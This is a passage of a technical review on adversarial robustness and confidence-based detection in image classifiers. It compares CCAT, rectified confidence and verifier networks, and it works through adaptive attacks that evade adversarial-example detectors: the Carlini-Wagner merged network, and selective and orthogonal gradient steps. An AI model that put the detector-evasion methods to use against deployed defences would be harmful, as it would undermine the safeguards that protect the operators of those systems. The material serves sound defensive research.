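The robust networks clearly do better, but the 0.67 on clean images cannot be an average gap as defined above. Most of the undefended networks are about 95% accurate and very confident, so their average gap should be well below 0.1. Grabinski and colleagues define the error with an adjustable exponent, and as the exponent grows, the error approaches the largest gap at any confidence level. A large exponent may explain the high values, so they are better for comparing the two groups than for judging either one.

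The measure is also uninformative when a network is nearly always wrong, because it then equals the network's average confidence in its mistakes. Under PGD on CIFAR-100, it was almost the same for undefended networks (0.22) and robust ones (0.23), and Grabinski and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this similarity.

### Why the advantage shrinks on the Square attack

Grabinski and colleagues used ROC curves to measure directly how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions in robust and undefended networks. On clean images, it did so about equally well in both groups. When they compared correctly classified clean images with successful PGD attacks, the robust networks' confidence could detect the attacks, while the undefended networks' confidence failed completely. On the Square attack, the undefended networks did almost as well as the robust ones.

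They attribute this to adversarially trained networks overfitting to the attacks used in training. Those attacks are mostly gradient-based, like PGD, so the training would not help much against an attack that makes random changes. As evidence, they note that undefended CIFAR networks were sometimes more accurate than robust ones under the Square attack.

Another explanation is that the Square attack, like a minimum-norm attack, stops once the label changes, so it should leave even an undefended network with low confidence. The undefended networks may therefore have caught up because this attack is easier to detect, without the robust networks doing any worse.

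AUROCs for individual CIFAR-10 networks support this second explanation. They show how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions.

| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Undefended | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
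| WideResNet-28-10 | Undefended | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, learnable activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

All four robust networks do slightly better on the Square attack than on PGD, whereas overfitting to PGD should have made them do worse. The gap narrows because the undefended networks improve more. For these architectures, the robust networks still lead by 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC on the Square attack.

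The ImageNet results do not fit the overfitting explanation either. Under the Square attack, the undefended network's accuracy was 11%, compared with 42–61% for the robust networks. Running PGD on undefended networks and stopping it at the first success would help decide between the two explanations.

### Pooling and activation functions

Two parts of a network's architecture also seem to affect its confidence. One is pooling, which shrinks the network's internal image as it passes from layer to layer. Keeping only every second value can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, which is called aliasing. Frequency low cut pooling avoids this by keeping only the low frequencies. When Grabinski and colleagues combined several pooling methods with adversarial training, frequency low cut pooling gave the highest AUROC under both attacks.

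The other is the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. Nearly all the networks in the study use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Earlier work had linked ReLU to high confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. The one network with a learnable activation function was less confident in its mistakes but stayed confident in its correct predictions.

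Both gains in the table are small, at 0.024 and 0.012 under PGD. The networks with modified and standard pooling also differed in training method, so the pooling may not account for the whole difference. Grabinski and colleagues call their evidence on activation functions sparse. They found only a marginal effect from either change on images with ordinary corruptions such as fog or blur.

### Less confidence or better separation?

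More recent measurements show that robust networks are often less confident than they are accurate. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested 23 networks from RobustBench using a signed calibration error, which is positive when accuracy exceeds confidence. The error was positive on clean images for 21 of them. The most robust CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 93% and a signed error of 0.27, so its average confidence was about 66%.

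Ledda and colleagues derived this underconfidence for a simplified case with two classes. Let t be the true probability of the first class, p the network's estimate, and β the amount by which an attack can lower the probability of whichever class is correct. Adversarial training then minimises

−t · log(p − β) − (1 − t) · log(1 − p − β)

and the minimum is at

p = t − β(2t − 1)

Without an attacker, β is 0 and the best estimate is the true probability, t. If t is 0.95 and β is 0.2, the best estimate falls to 0.77. The estimate moves towards 0.5 because an attack raises the network's loss more when the network has given the correct class little probability. The derivation assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the attack is equally strong whatever the network predicts, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

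A uniform drop in confidence would not change the ranking of the images, so it would not change the AUROC. Testing whether adversarial training does more than this requires comparing right and wrong predictions within the same network. Bai and colleagues did so for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, measuring the average gap between the two highest probabilities.

| Network | Images | Accuracy | Gap when right | Gap when wrong |
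|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Clean | 95.3% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Undefended | PGD, 20 steps | 0.1% | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Undefended | AutoAttack | 0.0% | – | 0.986 |
| Adversarially trained | Clean | 83.5% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Adversarially trained | PGD, 20 steps | 44.2% | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| Adversarially trained | AutoAttack | 40.8% | 0.774 | 0.553 |

Adversarial training lowers the gap by 0.13 for correct clean predictions and by 0.36 for PGD mistakes. PGD mistakes have a larger gap than correct clean predictions on the undefended network, but a smaller one on the adversarially trained network. The training therefore lowers confidence and also improves the separation between PGD mistakes and correct clean predictions.

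The improvement has limits. PGD mistakes have a larger gap than ordinary mistakes on clean images (0.635 compared with 0.434), so a threshold would tend to catch ordinary errors more readily than attacks. Under PGD, the averages for right and wrong predictions are only 0.13 apart. Grabinski and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.96, which suggests much less overlap between right and wrong predictions, so the strength of the signal probably varies a lot with the network and the attack's settings. On clean images, their robust networks had slightly lower AUROCs than the undefended ones, despite being less overconfident.

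Underconfidence gives some protection against attacks meant to raise confidence. Ledda and colleagues ran 150 steps of PGD at 8/255 to make CIFAR-10 networks as confident as possible in the class they already predicted. The most robust network's signed error fell only from 0.27 to 0.19, so the network was still underconfident.

They also tested whether the entropy of the output could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images of ten classes the networks had never seen. Any prediction for an unseen class is wrong, so the attacker only has to make the network more confident in it. For six robust networks, the AUROC was 0.82–0.84 without an attack. Under an attack with a budget of 8/255, it fell to 0.64–0.68 for five networks and to 0.35 for the sixth. The sixth network had a robust accuracy of about 64%, similar to some of the others, so resistance to label changes does not ensure a reliable confidence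 score.

An attacker can also lower the confidence of correct predictions, causing false alarms. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training mainly corrects overconfidence and neglects such cases. It gives the example of an image that a network still classified correctly, but with only 2.3% confidence. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) tested attacks that raise or lower confidence without changing the predicted label, and found that existing defences and recalibration methods still had significant limitations against them.

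### Comparing a plain network with a robust one

A plain network and a robust one often respond differently to the same attack. Bai and colleagues found that perturbations aimed at the robust network alone did little harm to the plain one. A system can use this difference to decide which network to trust. The simplest way is to average their probabilities with a weight w on the robust network:

p_mixed = (1 − w) · p_plain + w · p_robust

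Under attack, the plain network may give a wrong class a probability of 1, which adds at most 1 − w to that class's average. The robust network still determines the label if its highest probability exceeds its second highest by at least (1 − w)/w, which is 0.67 for w = 0.6. Averaging works because the robust network usually has a large lead when it is right under attack. When it is wrong on a clean image, its lead is usually small, so the plain network can correct it.

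Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, found this pattern in robust networks trained by several different methods. They transformed the robust network's logits to widen the gap between large and small leads, then mixed in the plain network's output. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 percentage points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy was only 0.87 points lower. The mixture never rejects an image, but the result shows that a robust network's confidence is useful even under strong attacks designed for the mixture.

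The earlier adaptive smoothing method comes closer to a detector. A third network receives features from inside both classifiers and chooses w, the robust classifier's weight, for each image, raising it when the image looks attacked. The third network's design comes from a detector that Carlini and Wagner had defeated by attacking the classifier and detector together, so Bai, Anderson and colleagues trained the network on attacks that also tried to lower w. In a CIFAR-100 test, the combined system classified 1,173 more clean images correctly than the robust network alone but made 404 more mistakes under AutoAttack. The attacker could use the gradients of all three networks. However, the method is mainly reliable against the kinds of attack used to train it.

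A 2026 system compares confidence directly. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, study classifiers built on public encoders, which are networks that turn images into general-purpose features. Their system, ZePAD, has one branch with two adversarially trained public encoders and another with an encoder that the defender trains privately on clean images. It flags an image if

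confidence of the robust branch − confidence of the clean branch > 0.1

The clean branch should be more confident on ordinary images, and the robust branch on attacked ones. The rule based on this difference correctly classified an average of 82.5% of CIFAR-10 images as clean or attacked across eleven kinds of public encoder. The averages were 79.0% on a set of animal photographs and 63.9% on house numbers, and the lowest result for any single encoder was 52.4%. These accuracy figures do not show how many of the errors were false alarms.

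These attacks came from AdvEncoder, which builds perturbations from the public encoder without knowing the final task. AdvEncoder did not target the private encoder, so the perturbation probably acted on the clean branch like unfamiliar noise and lowered its confidence. A PGD attack on the clean branch would normally raise that confidence. If it rose to 0.99, the robust branch's confidence could be at most 0.01 higher, and the rule would accept the image.

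## Can a network be trained to be unsure about attacked inputs?

Training can make a network much less confident about attacked images than about clean ones, but the effect is weakest against an attacker who searches hard for confident mistakes. The best-known method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, did well in its designers' tests but lost most of its advantage under L∞ attacks when other researchers targeted each wrong class in turn. Later methods train an extra output or a second network to judge the classifier's answer. The newest of these, from November 2026, still accepts more than half of the L∞ attacks designed to evade it.

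### A target that slides towards a uniform guess

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to predict the correct class everywhere in the ball around a training image and sets no target outside it. Stutz and colleagues note that adversarial examples often lie just beyond the ball, and they suspect that training for high confidence inside it causes this. A network cannot sensibly extend high confidence to arbitrary images, because far enough from a picture of a cat there are pictures of other things, but it can reasonably give every class equal probability almost anywhere.

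Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) therefore trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. Each training step works as follows:

1. The trainer leaves half of the batch unaltered, with the ordinary labels.
2. For every other image, the trainer searches for the perturbation that makes the network most confident in a wrong class.
3. The trainer measures the size of that perturbation and sets a target for the network's output. The larger the perturbation, the closer the target is to a uniform distribution.
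4. The trainer updates the weights to bring the outputs closer to the targets.

The attack in step 2 solves

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ) ]

Ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the true class instead, which can leave the remaining probability spread over several wrong classes. A confidence threshold would reject such an image, so an attacker facing one must give a single wrong class a high probability. Stutz and colleagues also changed the search so that it keeps a step only if it raises the objective, and otherwise shortens the step length.

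The target in step 3 is a mixture of the true label and a uniform distribution over the K classes:

target = λ(δ) · onehot(y) + (1 − λ(δ)) · 1/K

λ(δ) = ( 1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε) )^ρ

Here onehot(y) is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The exponent ρ controls how quickly the target flattens, and the main experiments use ρ = 10.

Suppose there are ten classes, ρ = 10, the budget is 0.03, and the attack changes each pixel value by at most 0.003. The perturbation is a tenth of the budget, so λ = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. The remaining 0.651 is split evenly among the ten classes, 0.065 each, so the true class gets 0.349 + 0.065 = 0.414. With ρ = 1, it would get 0.91. The table covers other perturbation sizes for ρ = 10.

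| Share of the budget used | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Softer targets also remove a conflict that lowers the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues give an example in which 30% of the data are at one point and 70% are at another, exactly ε away, with a different label. An attack can move either point onto the other, so during training the first point has its own label with a weight of 0.3 and the other label with a weight of 0.7. The network learns the wrong label there and misclassifies 30% of clean inputs. Under CCAT, an input that has moved by ε has a uniform target, which favours neither label. The clean labels therefore determine the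 network's prediction at each point, and it makes no errors on clean inputs.

The same benefit appears in real networks. When no inputs were rejected, CCAT misclassified 10.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.6% for ordinary adversarial training that also used half clean and half attacked images. An undefended network misclassified 8.3%.

### Results in the original tests

Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT with their usual confidence threshold, which rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. On SVHN, the threshold for CCAT was about 0.6.

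No single attack came close to finding all of CCAT's mistakes, so the evaluation combined the results of up to seven attacks. The table gives the robust error after rejection. Both networks were trained only on L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03, and both could reject images.

| Dataset | Attack budget | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | L∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
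| SVHN | L2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| SVHN | L0, 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0, 10 pixels | 74.4% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT did worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack used to train both. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had an error of only 43.5% against that attack, but it had roughly ten times as many weights.

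The big gains are against attacks that neither network was trained on. The L2 budget partly explains this. Even if an attacker spreads an L2 perturbation of length 2 evenly over all 3,072 values, each value changes by 2/√3072, or about 0.036, so an attacker who uses the whole budget always leaves the training ball. Ordinary adversarial training sets no target outside the ball. CCAT trains the network to assign equal probability to every class at the edge of the ball, and the network tends to keep doing so beyond it.

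CCAT also had low confidence on images made from random noise. Stutz and colleagues adjusted the noise to make the network as confident as possible. CCAT rejected all of these images on both datasets, while the adversarially trained networks accepted 75% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on SVHN.

### Targeting each wrong class in turn

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, trained CCAT networks with the original settings and attacked them again. Their attack maximises log p_j for each wrong class j and keeps the most confident result. They compared it with the original PGD attack, which used 1,000 steps and ten restarts.

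They measured robust accuracy with detection. An image counts as a success if the system accepts the clean version and classifies it correctly, and no perturbation within the budget produces a mistake that the system accepts. Rejecting an attacked image therefore doesn't lower this score, but rejecting a clean one does.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Original attack | Each class in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
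| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The original attack raises the confidence of whichever wrong class currently scores highest. On a network trained to give almost uniform outputs, the class that scores highest early on is probably a poor guide to which class's confidence the attacker can raise most. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a similar drop. With a threshold that rejected 5% of correctly classified images, CCAT's accuracy on the accepted CIFAR-10 images was 51.7% under ordinary PGD but 34.2% under a multi-target attack. The accuracy of a TRADES network with a confidence threshold fell only from 57.6%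 to 53.7%.

Under the stronger attack, CCAT does worse than ordinary adversarial training on SVHN and CIFAR-10. When Chen and colleagues gave an adversarially trained network its own confidence threshold, its robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 was 46.1% on SVHN and 50.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.3% and 27.7% for CCAT. CCAT also did worse on both datasets at 16/255. It kept a clear advantage only on handwritten digits, where the adversarially trained network scored zero at the larger budget. These attacks all used L∞ budgets, so the results don't show whether CCAT's large L2 advantage would survive the same kind of search.

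Chen and colleagues were promoting their own method, which might make a reader wary of how they treated rival methods. This matters less for a successful attack than for a failed one, because a network either accepts an adversarial example or it does not.

They also found that, with an attack budget of 0.4, changes of at most 0.02 were enough to make CCAT reject 99.3% of handwritten digits. This is unsurprising given the training targets. The confidence of a network that matched them exactly would drop below the SVHN threshold of 0.6 once an attack had used about 6% of the budget, which is less than half the step between adjacent pixel values.

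Whether this is a fault depends on the consequences of a rejection. A self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to step in. Chen and colleagues therefore also computed a loss that counts a rejection as an error if the perturbation is within the first twentieth of the budget. CCAT's loss was 100% on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, so an attacker could make the system fail on every image. Adversarial training with a confidence threshold had a loss of 54% on SVHN and 50% on CIFAR-10. This difference is not visible in a robust error that treats every rejection of an attacked image as harmless.

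### Estimating the probability of the true class

Pang and colleagues start from true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the true class. It equals ordinary confidence when the prediction is right and is lower when the prediction is wrong. A working system cannot use true confidence because computing it requires the correct label, but it shows how much a good estimate could help. The table gives the accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images when the threshold rejects at most 5% of correct predictions.

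| Network | Images | No rejection | Threshold on confidence | Threshold on true confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Clean | 95.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Undefended | PGD, 10 steps | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained | Clean | 82.7% | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| Adversarially trained | PGD, 10 steps | 53.6% | 57.2% | 88.8% |

Their method estimates true confidence by correcting ordinary confidence. Let c(x) be the network's confidence. A small extra network, which takes its input from the classifier's last hidden layer, outputs a number A(x) between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

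R(x) = c(x) · A(x)

The ideal correction, A*, is the probability the network gives the true class divided by its confidence. It equals 1 for every correct prediction. If the network gives a wrong class 0.8 and the true class 0.1, the ideal correction is 0.125 and the rectified confidence is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. The trainer fits A on adversarial examples while training the classifier, by penalising the gap between the rectified confidence and the probability of the true class.

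Pang and colleagues then prove that two thresholds together can separate right predictions from wrong ones. The argument is simplest with true confidence, the probability the network gives to the true class. If the first threshold keeps only images on which the network's confidence exceeds 0.5, then true confidence is above 0.5 whenever the prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, a wrong class has more than 0.5, which leaves less than 0.5 for the true class. A second threshold of 0.5 on true confidence therefore separates the two cases.

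The full theorem allows for errors in the estimate. It requires the correction to be close to ideal at both images:

|A(x) − A*(x)| ≤ ξ/2, with 0 ≤ ξ < 1

(A similar bound on the ratio of A to A* also suffices.) If the confidence at both images exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), then R is above 0.5 for the right prediction and below 0.5 for the wrong one. The proof needs only a line for each case:

- Right prediction: A* is 1, so A is at least 1 − ξ/2, and R ≥ c(1 − ξ/2) > 1/2.
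- Wrong prediction: the true class has at most 1 − c, so R ≤ (1 − c) + cξ/2 = 1 − c(1 − ξ/2) < 1/2.

For example, if ξ = 0.2, A may be off by up to 0.1 and the confidence must exceed 0.556. At a confidence of 0.6, a correct prediction has a rectified confidence of at least 0.54, and a wrong one has at most 0.46.

The theorem is correct, but most of the difficulty is in meeting its condition. A has to be accurate on images designed to fool the system, and the attacker can target A too. The defender also cannot check the condition, because computing ξ requires the true label. A poor estimate can satisfy the condition with a large ξ, but the confidence threshold then becomes very strict (0.91 at ξ = 0.9).

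Pang and colleagues argue that learning A is feasible, because learning it to within ξ/2 is about as hard as a classification task with 2/ξ classes. For ξ = 0.1, that means 20 classes, and from typical accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they estimate that 70–90% of test images would meet the condition. This estimate applies to images from the same distribution as the training data. They compare meeting the condition everywhere in a ball around each image to training a classifier with guaranteed robustness, which is much harder.

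### How much rectified confidence adds

Pang and colleagues' main tests use rectified confidence alone, without the separate confidence threshold that the theorem requires. They explain that two thresholds make it hard to control the share of correct predictions that are rejected. They also acknowledge that only some inputs pass the confidence threshold. In one of their tests, about half of the adversarial examples passed it.

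The gains over plain confidence were small. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions under 100-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.768 to 0.776, and accuracy on accepted images rose from 57.3% to 58.2%. Adding the correction to CCAT raised its AUROC from 0.637 to 0.662. All of these attacks targeted only the classifier.

Pang and colleagues also designed five attacks, each with 500 steps and ten restarts, that aimed for both a wrong label and a high rectified confidence. They report that their method still outperformed the baselines. For plain confidence on an adversarially trained network, accuracy on accepted images was 52.2% under the most damaging of the five attacks.

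Another test used an attack that searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled both the classifier and the detector. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size rose from 0.87 for the classifier alone to 3.28 for both. However, the attack on both counted as successful only if the image's rectified confidence was above the median of the training set. A system with that threshold would reject about half of its own training images, so the result is little evidence of robustness at a threshold that a defender would use.

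Chen and colleagues later attacked this method too, maximising the product of A and the probability of each wrong class in turn. With thresholds that rejected 5% of correctly classified clean images (1% for handwritten digits), rectified confidence did slightly worse than plain confidence on all three datasets. Robust accuracy with detection was 48.8% with rectified confidence and 50.0% with plain confidence on CIFAR-10, 44.8% and 46.1% on SVHN, and 91.2% and 91.6% on handwritten digits. These results suggest that the correction's advantage is too small to rely on, but they do not show that it does harm, because the differences are small and Chen and colleagues trained each network only once.

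Changing the rejection rule made more difference than either training method. Chen and colleagues kept the adversarially trained networks but replaced the confidence threshold with a consistency check. The system runs a short PGD attack on each image, within a radius of 0.0055, and rejects the image if the predicted label changes. Robust accuracy with detection rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.1% to 55.8% on SVHN, even under attacks designed to defeat the check. The check adds ten gradient steps per image.

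### A second network as verifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, and its score for an image is

s(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier predicts)

Suppose the classifier labels an attacked image of a cat "truck" with a confidence of 0.99. If the verifier gives "truck" only 0.1, the score is 0.9, regardless of the classifier's confidence. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images.

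Unlike CCAT, this method does not train any network to be unsure. It trains the verifier to recover the correct label from attacked images, and doubt about the classifier's wrong answer follows from that. The training images come from an attack on both networks. For an image x of class y and a chosen wrong class r, the trainer searches within 8/255 of x for the image u that solves

minimise CE(f(u), r) − CE(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

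CE is cross-entropy, f is the classifier and g is the verifier. The first term pushes the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from y. The third term, G, makes the classifier's inner activity resemble the activity that a genuine member of r produces.

G relies on what Vashagh and Razavi-Far call activation signatures. For each class, they select up to 256 units in the classifier's later layers whose activity best distinguishes genuine members of the class from attacked images that the classifier assigns to it. They then record those units' typical activity on clean images. G is small when an image is close to the signature of class r and farther from the other classes' signatures. The system uses the signatures only during training, so checking an image takes one run of each network.

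The verifier then trains on clean images and on the attacked images with their original labels. An extra loss term keeps the verifier's output on clean images close to the classifier's.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier with attacks designed with knowledge of both networks to produce a chosen wrong class. The table gives the AUROC and the share of successful attacks that the verifier accepted. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

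| Dataset | Attack | AUROC | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 0.791 | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, L2 3.0 | 0.645 | 95.6% |
| SVHN | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 0.808 | 56.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner, L2 3.0 | 0.715 | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 0.799 | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner, L2 3.0 | 0.879 | 37.6% |

Two other L∞ attacks that the verifier was not trained on gave almost the same results as PGD. The L2 attack was far more successful on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On SVHN, the verifier rejected only 5.5% of the L2 attacks, about the same percentage as it rejected of clean images, even though its AUROC was 0.715.

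The verifier did much better than four simpler detectors when each was tested against an attack on its own score. Plain confidence, one of the four, had an AUROC of 0.027 on CIFAR-10 and accepted 99.4% of the attacks. But the simpler detectors used the undefended classifier, while the verifier was trained with a form of adversarial training. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the attacked images from the verifier's training in one CIFAR-10 experiment, its AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.010. A fairer comparison would have used the confidence of an adversarially trained network.

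The signatures did not help detection. Setting the weight of G to zero raised the AUROC under adaptive PGD from 0.791 to 0.832 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.805 to 0.855 on SVHN. It also reduced the share of these attacks that the verifier accepted on CIFAR-10, from 57.2% to 51.1%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report this and credit the signatures only with making the verifier more accurate on clean images. Detection may have suffered because G diverts part of a short, seven-step attack from fooling the verifier, so the verifier trains on weaker examples. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried only one non-zero weight, and a smaller one might do less damage.

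The design's main benefit is that the classifier keeps its clean accuracy, which was 93.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.8% for the adversarially trained network of Chen and colleagues. Its security is less impressive. Nearly every attack on the classifier reached its chosen class, so more than half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 still produced a mistake that the full verifier accepted. The network of Chen and colleagues, which has no detector, failed on 52.4% of images at the same budget, but that figure includes ordinary mistakes on clean images and attacks that produced any wrong class.

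## What happens when the attacker also targets the detector?

Many detectors that catch nearly every fixed attack catch almost none of the attacks designed to evade them. Between 2017 and 2021, four studies used such attacks to defeat or seriously weaken more than a dozen published detectors. Most of those detectors protected networks that had no other defense, and the few results for detectors with adversarial training are less one-sided.

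### Two conditions at once

For a targeted attack, the attacker needs an image x′ that meets two conditions without exceeding the budget:

class(x′) = t and s(x′) ≤ τ, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here t is the target class, s is the detector's score and τ is its threshold. PGD can pursue only one objective, so attackers have usually added the two together:

minimise L(x′, t) + λ · s(x′) within the ball

The loss L falls as the network becomes more confident in class t. The weight λ sets how much lowering the detector score counts relative to lowering the loss.

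A simplified example shows why λ matters. Suppose the attacker has an L2 budget of 5.5 units and can move the image in two perpendicular directions. Moving 3 units in the first direction changes the label, and moving 4 units in the second gets the image past the detector. Doing both requires a perturbation of length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a successful attack exists within the budget. If each unit of movement lowers its own term by the same amount before weighting, an attacker who minimizes the weighted sum uses the whole budget and moves in the two directions in the ratio 1 to λ.

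| λ | Movement against the classifier | Movement against the detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.92 | 2.46 | Target class, but flagged |
| 1.0 | 3.89 | 3.89 | Target class, but flagged |
| 1.3 | 3.35 | 4.36 | Successful attack |
| 2.0 | 2.46 | 4.92 | Not flagged, but still the correct class |

Only values of λ between about 1.06 and 1.54 work. With any other value, the attacker goes too far in one direction and not far enough in the other, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste.

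Choosing a value is harder with real networks because the range that works differs from image to image, and the attacker does not know it in advance. Because the losses are nonlinear, a value that works at the end of the search may also be wrong at the start. In the worst case, no single value works throughout the search.

### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight altogether. In their selective attack, the attacker looks at the current prediction and follows only one gradient at each step:

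use ∇L(x′, t) if class(x′) ≠ t

use ∇s(x′) if class(x′) = t

The attacker moves against the chosen gradient and projects the image back into the ball. In the example above, the attacker moves 3 units in the first direction until the label changes, then 4 units in the second. The attacker no longer has to balance two gradients of very different sizes.

Because the rule checks only the class, once the image is classified as the target class, the attacker keeps lowering the detector's score, even after the score falls below the threshold. Attacked images can therefore end up with lower scores than clean ones, which would push the AUROC below 0.5.

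The selective attack can stall when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step against the classifier then undoes the last step against the detector. The orthogonal attack removes the part of each gradient that lies along the other:

use ∇L − proj(∇L onto ∇s) if class(x′) ≠ t

use ∇s − proj(∇s onto ∇L) if class(x′) = t

where proj(a onto b) = (a · b / b · b) b. (In the usual notation, the published formula has the two gradients inside the projection the other way round, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.)

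Suppose ∇L is (1, 2), ∇s is (−1, 0) and the step size is 0.1. An ordinary step against ∇L moves the image by (−0.1, −0.2), which lowers the loss by 0.5 but raises the detector's score by 0.1. Subtracting the projection of ∇L onto ∇s, which is (1, 0), leaves (0, 2). A step against this remainder lowers the loss by 0.4, a fifth less than the ordinary step, and leaves the detector's score unchanged, at least for small steps.

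### Ten detectors in 2017

For several years before these techniques, attackers built a new loss function for each detector. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2017 for ten detectors from seven papers. Five gave no added robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the average L2 size of the perturbation the attacker needed, so a detector that helped made attacks larger but didn't necessarily stop them.

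Even against Carlini and Wagner's own fixed attack, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed. One detector, which used the activity of the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples from two simpler attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images. Another detector flagged images whose inner representation was unlike those of training images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical by this measure than the originals.

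Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relied on adversarial examples having unusually large values on the last few principal components, which are patterns in how pixel values vary together. Carlini and Wagner found that this worked on handwritten digits because the border pixels in that dataset are almost always exactly zero, and standard attacks change them slightly. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

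For detectors that were separate neural networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into a single network with an extra class for attacked images:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each of the N ordinary classes

G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

where D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. If the classifier's logits are (5, 2, 1) and D is 0.4, the extra class scores 7 and wins. If D is −0.4, it scores 3 and the first class wins. An ordinary targeted attack on G therefore meets both conditions, because the target class has to beat the extra class as well as the other ordinary ones. One such detector had caught 98% of fixed attacks on handwritten digits. The merged attack succeeded every time, and the average perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.31.

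The most resistant of the ten detectors ran the network many times with dropout and flagged images on which the runs disagreed. It caught 95% of fixed Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 and 60% of the examples from the first adaptive attack, which used a merged network like G. That attack failed because the detector measured disagreement between probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of the constant c worked.

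Carlini and Wagner then left the disagreement score out of the objective. They fixed several copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and searched for an image that all of them would assign to the target class. When the copies agree, the disagreement score is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed a perturbation about five times as large as without the detector, but the perturbation was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only detector they had not completely broken.

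### Evading the noise test

Roth and colleagues' noise test, which flags an image if random noise moves its logits towards another class, still caught 71.4% of attacks optimised over noisy copies. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* explains why by splitting the shift for class i into two parts. With y as the predicted class and η as the noise,

shift = s₁ + s₂

s₁ = average over η of [ Z(x + η)ᵢ − Z(x + η)_y ]

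s₂ = Z(x)_y − Z(x)ᵢ

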